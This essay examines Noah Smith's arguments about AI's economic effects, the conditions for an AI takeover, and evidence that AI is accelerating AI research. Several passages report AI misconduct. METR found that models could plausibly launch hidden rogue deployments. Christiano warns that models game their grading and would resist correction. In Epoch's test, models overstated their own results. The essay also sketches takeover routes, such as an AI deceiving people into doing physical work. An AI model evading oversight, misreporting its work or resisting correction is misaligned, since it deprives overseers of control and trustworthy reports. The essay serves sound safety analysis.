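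A reader objected that nobody builds physical capital endlessly. Machines wear out, and each additional one is usually worth less than the last. For example, a company that spends $100 million a year on chips that last five years will never own more than $500 million worth, because after five years all its spending goes to replacing old chips. Smith agreed that there is a limit. He expects AI to raise capital per worker to a new level, as industrialization did when machinery replaced a few tools and farm animals, but he doesn't expect output to grow forever.

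How much this adds depends on how many tasks machines can do. In a simple model of the economy, output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power α, where α is the share of tasks that machines do:

$$\frac{Y}{L} \propto \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If machines do a third of all tasks, doubling the capital per worker raises output per worker by 26%. If they do two-thirds, output per worker rises by 59%. Doubling the capital doubles the output only when machines can do everything, and at that point the returns to building more machines no longer diminish. So the size of Smith's first gain depends on whether AI can replace people at nearly every task, a question he set aside in March.

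Smith told another reader that capital's contribution to output is a physical fact that people will have to deal with. The reader replied that higher productivity doesn't determine who owns the machines or who receives the income from them. Who receives the income already matters. Marketplace reports that wages are not keeping up with inflation despite strong productivity growth.

### The know-how at Zeiss

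Smith's second route concerns practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, even the people who work at Zeiss don't know how the company makes the mirrors so smooth. Each employee knows a different set of small tricks, often without realising it, so a rival can't steal the method by hacking a computer or hiring a few engineers.

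He thinks AI could collect such knowledge. Workers would wear cameras and gloves that record what they do, and sensors throughout the factory would record the results. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes. The company would try them, keep the ones that helped and repeat the process. Smith's example is refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply, and he hopes American ones could catch up much faster. He adds that companies might invest less in new methods if their rivals could learn them so easily.

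The main objection, from the same reader who raised the limits on capital, is that a recording shows what people do but not why. The workers may not know why, or there may be no reason. Smith answered that AI can notice many details that people miss. That helps, but he doesn't discuss steps that skilled workers nearly always do correctly. The recordings contain hardly any failures to compare these with, so AI can't tell whether such a step matters. Somebody has to do it differently on purpose and see whether the glass gets worse.

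His own example has a similar problem. American refiners can record their own workers, but those workers don't know the Chinese methods. AI would have to help them rediscover the methods by experiment, which is how GPT-5 found its recipes for making protein. This might go much faster than it did for people, but the chemistry would still take time, and a failed trial in a large refinery costs far more than one in a tiny laboratory well.

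### Cloud laws

The third route is the most speculative. Linguists and computer scientists tried for decades to find the rules by which people convey meaning, with little success. Then language models learned to write like people, though nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that much of the world is also too complicated for simple laws but not completely chaotic. He uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns that technology can exploit but no person can grasp or explain. He suggests looking for them in economics and politics, and in physical systems such as plasma and turbulent air.

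AlphaFold, which a reader mentioned, is probably the best example so far, because it predicts protein shapes for which biologists have no short formula.

One reader objected that engineers already control systems they don't understand. A thermostat switches the heating on and off according to the room's temperature, without any theory of how heat moves through the house. More elaborate controllers also work by correcting errors quickly, and the reader thought AI had improved on them only marginally, for example in fusion reactors. Smith replied by asking why simple feedback had never produced natural language. This is a fair answer, because feedback can hold a system near a target but can't write a paragraph or design a new material. Another reader, with a doctorate in control theory, added that many controllers rely on an explicit model of the system, so a better model from AI could help.

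The more serious objection is that there is too little data. Language models learned from trillions of words, whereas the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. Even with very detailed data, the best models in a contest to predict how families' lives would turn out barely beat a simple formula, so if those data contained a cloud law, nobody found it. People also change their behaviour when somebody starts to exploit a pattern in it, so a regularity in share prices may disappear once enough traders know about it. Physics and materials are more promising places to look than economics, because plasma doesn't adapt to what people learn about it and a laboratory can run the same experiment thousands of times.

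## Could AI take control without surpassing humans at everything?

AI can't yet do most whole jobs, which is one reason it has changed the economy so little. Smith doesn't think it would have to do everything people can do in order to take control of the planet. In March Smith bet that the AI of that day could defeat humanity if it had three things it lacked:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
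- highly capable robots
- automation of every step in the production of AI

### The strong and weak parts of the bet

Smith is right that one side can dominate another without being better at everything. Some animals have sharper senses than people, but people took over the planet because they were better at things like planning, making weapons and organising large groups. So the fact that AI is still worse than people at some tasks should reassure us only if those tasks would matter in a conflict.

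But he gives no argument that the three additions would be enough. People would be in a much better position than animals were, because they would know they were in a fight, they have armies and power stations, and they could use other AI systems against the hostile one. Taking over the world would also be a very long task with few second chances, whereas AI does best when it can check its work and try again. It also still makes strange errors of judgement on ordinary office projects.

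The additions are also bigger than they sound, because an AI that could run mines, chip factories and power stations without people, and learn from its mistakes, would be far more capable than any model of March 2026. They make the bet more plausible, but they also make it mostly about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Smith suggests that people who don't want to hand over control should think about restricting full autonomy, robots or the full automation of AI production. His bet is that the three together would be sufficient for AI to take control, but restricting one of them helps only if AI can't take control without it. An AI without robots might pay or deceive people into doing physical work. One that couldn't make its own chips would have a reason to keep people alive, since its hardware would eventually wear out, but it could still try to control them. Autonomy is the hardest for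 an AI to do without, because an AI that can't act for long on its own can't carry out a long plan. It is probably also the hardest to restrict, because customers want agents that need less supervision.

Smith doubts that anyone will try. He jokes in a footnote that people will still be using AI to sell business software "right up until the end". He is more afraid that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. That would require none of his three conditions, because the terrorists would supply the goal, the persistence and the physical work, and AI would supply only expertise. Restricting robots or automated chip factories would not help prevent it.

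### How long can AI work alone?

METR's estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from late February. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three to four months, as in the estimates that Williams cites, it would have reached about 70 to 115 hours by late November, or about two to three working weeks. This extrapolates from a noisy measurement, but it fits OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, as described in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

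"Permanent" autonomy is a much higher bar. METR usually quotes the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting through 100 hours of work without a ruinous mistake, and the risk per hour stays the same. Its chance of getting through a working year of 2,000 hours is then:

$$0.5^{2000/100} = 0.5^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This calculation understates what AI can do, because real agents can recover from some mistakes and a company can run thousands of them at once. But it does show that an agent that can work for weeks may be far from one that can work indefinitely.

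Smith writes as if AI could have autonomy only if people gave it, but METR has found some evidence that AI might take it. Between March and June, METR's staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without people knowing about it, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. That is a long way from a takeover, since starting such a deployment is easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it. But it means a rule against giving AI full autonomy would not be enough without good monitoring.

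Memory has improved less. In February, Smith predicted that developers would eventually solve AI's lack of long-term memory and its inability to learn on the fly, but they have not done so yet. John C, the physicist who commented on the March essay, called the underlying problem "catastrophic forgetting" and noted that developers have to mix and schedule training data carefully to get around it. A finished model can save notes and reread them later, but this is closer to keeping a record than to learning a skill.

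The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that this is a serious weakness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The same weakness would hurt an AI in a conflict with people, who would change their tactics after every attack.

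### Robots

Google DeepMind announced new robot models in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running these models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was real but narrow factory work. At that success rate, a robot making one attempt a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone else would have to deal with each failure.

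General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. At that rate, it would complete three tasks in a row less than a quarter of the time if failures were independent. The simulation also leaves out many problems that real machines have, such as worn joints and dirty cameras.

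Smith's condition requires much more than this. To replace people in a hostile world, robots would have to exist in huge numbers, work in places nobody had prepared for them, and repair one another. Today even the automated laboratories that run day and night rely on students to fix their robots.

### Could AI make its own chips?

Producing AI requires an enormous physical industry. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Machines already do much of the handling inside a chip factory, but people build the factory and install and repair the equipment. The factory also depends on mines, chemical plants and power stations, which need workers too.

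Nobody has come close to automating all of this. AI can help design chips and find faults, but better software doesn't much shorten the years it takes to build a factory. Some of the necessary skills exist only in the habits of experienced workers, as Smith says of the mirror makers at Zeiss. An AI would have to learn those skills by experiment or get the workers to cooperate.

This makes chip production the most practical of the three things to restrict. The factories are few, large and easy to find, and they change slowly enough for governments to react. But limiting chip production could not stop companies from automating AI research, because they do that work on chips they already have.

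### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies are automating research faster than any other part of AI production. Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own figures. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites these figures and others from OpenAI, which measure how much researchers use AI rather than how much it helps them. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

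METR tried to measure how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

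In Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate varies with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark results | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
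| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times its earlier level, as the lower estimate has it, and AI's share is the same, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

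Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work. Even if models improve twice as fast on benchmarks, their usefulness may not grow twice as fast.

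There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The result also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current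 ones.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a doubled pace of progress is not enough by itself. Better AI does more research, but each improvement also takes more research than the last because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

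Suppose that each step of progress requires twice as much research as the one before, and that the first step takes a year. If each step makes AI research 1.5 times as productive, the second step takes 16 months, the third 21 and the fourth 28, so progress slows down. If each step makes research three times as productive, they take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on. On paper, an infinite number of steps then fits into three years:

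$$12 + 8 + 5.3 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 2/3} = 36 \text{ months}$$

In reality something would run out first, such as chips or electricity, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth. Smith (2026) summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, published on 20 November. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They concluded from their model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because past spending paid mostly for human researchers and AI may soon be a much cheaper substitute.

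The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of loop, this means each improvement must lead to another of equal size. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, each improvement leads to another only 10% to 20% as large. All the later rounds together then add 11% to 25% to the first improvement, which would help an AI company but fall far short of an explosion.

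Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings, published less than six weeks later, have weakened that argument. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could still fit a steady pace with a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam's point about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't compare it with Naam's figures.

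Patel thinks mathematics shows what will happen next, because AI research is also full of results that AI can check and practise on, such as how well a new model predicts text it has never seen. AI research may even suit AI better in one respect, because mathematicians want new theories and understanding, while an AI company mainly wants to know which methods work. Patel also cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central component, as useful. If progress often comes from combining existing ideas, AI's broad knowledge should help a great deal.

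One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company that targets the wrong measure gets an AI that is good at that measure, which is also Reed's worry about practice. Patel answers that progress in AI tends to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too. He also reports a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared data and designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did, and most of the gains in data came from filtering and artificial text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so an AI that is good only at AI research might be able to do it too.

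Patel's comparison with mathematics has a weakness, because a computer can check a proof easily, while testing a new training method means training models, which takes time and a lot of computing power. GovAI points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that copying AI systems could add the equivalent of millions. But those millions would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so doubling the number of researchers would not double progress.

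Epoch AI tested the central claim directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

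This is strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace the best AI researchers, but it comes from a single task. It is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can greatly speed up a laboratory while its human colleagues supply the best ideas. An intelligence explosion would need AI to supply those ideas too.

Experts disagree about how soon that might happen. Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged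 governments to act.

### Why Smith thinks the explosion may not matter

Smith became much more worried over the year. In December 2025, he wrote that he was not very afraid of superintelligence destroying humanity. He compared people speculating about it to ants speculating about what humans would do to their anthills. He granted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but thought it a mistake to let fear of such risks stop all invention.

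Two months later, Smith compared AI to a tiger. His pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, and he thought that a tiger would have killed him. People keep small pets partly because they can restrain them, and he wrote that from now on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger". The February essay also predicts early versions of all three conditions in the March bet. Smith expected AI to gain a long-term memory and act alone for longer, robots to give it more control of the physical world, and AI to write its own successors with hardly any human involvement.

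In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. By then Smith was arguing, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), that sceptics and China needed to be "properly scared".

When he introduced Naam's essay later that month, however, Smith still called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He doubted that the debate mattered much in practice, because AI was improving so quickly that it would look godlike by 2040 either way. In his November essay, he writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He suspects that this is the wrong discussion, because steady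 progress may be as dangerous as an explosion.

The March bet supports him on this point. The bet depends on what AI can do and what it controls, not on how quickly it gained those abilities and that control. If AI acquires a lasting memory, capable robots and its own factories over fifteen years of ordinary progress, people will be just as vulnerable at the end as if the same progress had taken two. Gradual change might even be harder to resist, because no single step would look alarming enough to stop.

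But speed affects what people can do in the meantime. Fifteen years would give researchers time to learn from failures in weaker systems, and governments time to pass laws and see whether they work. Someone who wants to slow AI down can therefore accept nearly everything Smith says. His argument is a stronger objection to people who hear Naam say that no explosion is coming and conclude that they can relax.

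### Christiano's warning and the human bottleneck

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks there is much less time. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said on a podcast with Patel that a takeover could come within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until AI systems are much safer and more secure.

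Three years from November 2026 is about the date by which Smith expected to win his bet. But Christiano's claim is far stronger. Smith says AI could take over if it had certain things, while Christiano says there is a high risk that it will. Christiano also gives a reason AI might want to take over, which Smith's bet leaves out. An AI that has learned to pursue high scores by any means has a motive to stop people from correcting it.

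Narayanan thinks people will remain in control for longer because they will remain necessary. He was responding to speculation about superintelligence set off by Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. He objects that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks does not automate a whole process, and that none of this guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion. The chart still showed 0% at its highest level of automation. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks.

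He considers this bottleneck a good thing. People don't need to approve every step, as long as they are involved at enough points and companies invest in helping them understand what the AI is doing. Epoch's test shows why this understanding matters. The models overstated their results, so a supervisor who read only their write-ups would have approved research that had failed.

Christiano and Narayanan disagree mostly about whether people will stay involved in AI research. If people are the slowest part of that research, a company that removes them will move faster than one that doesn't. Smith quotes a post saying that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, described AI that does AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, above models that sell. Narayanan accepts that human control could break down if companies fully automate AI research. He thinks governments should regulate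 that automation directly, and that this would be more practical than regulating superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.
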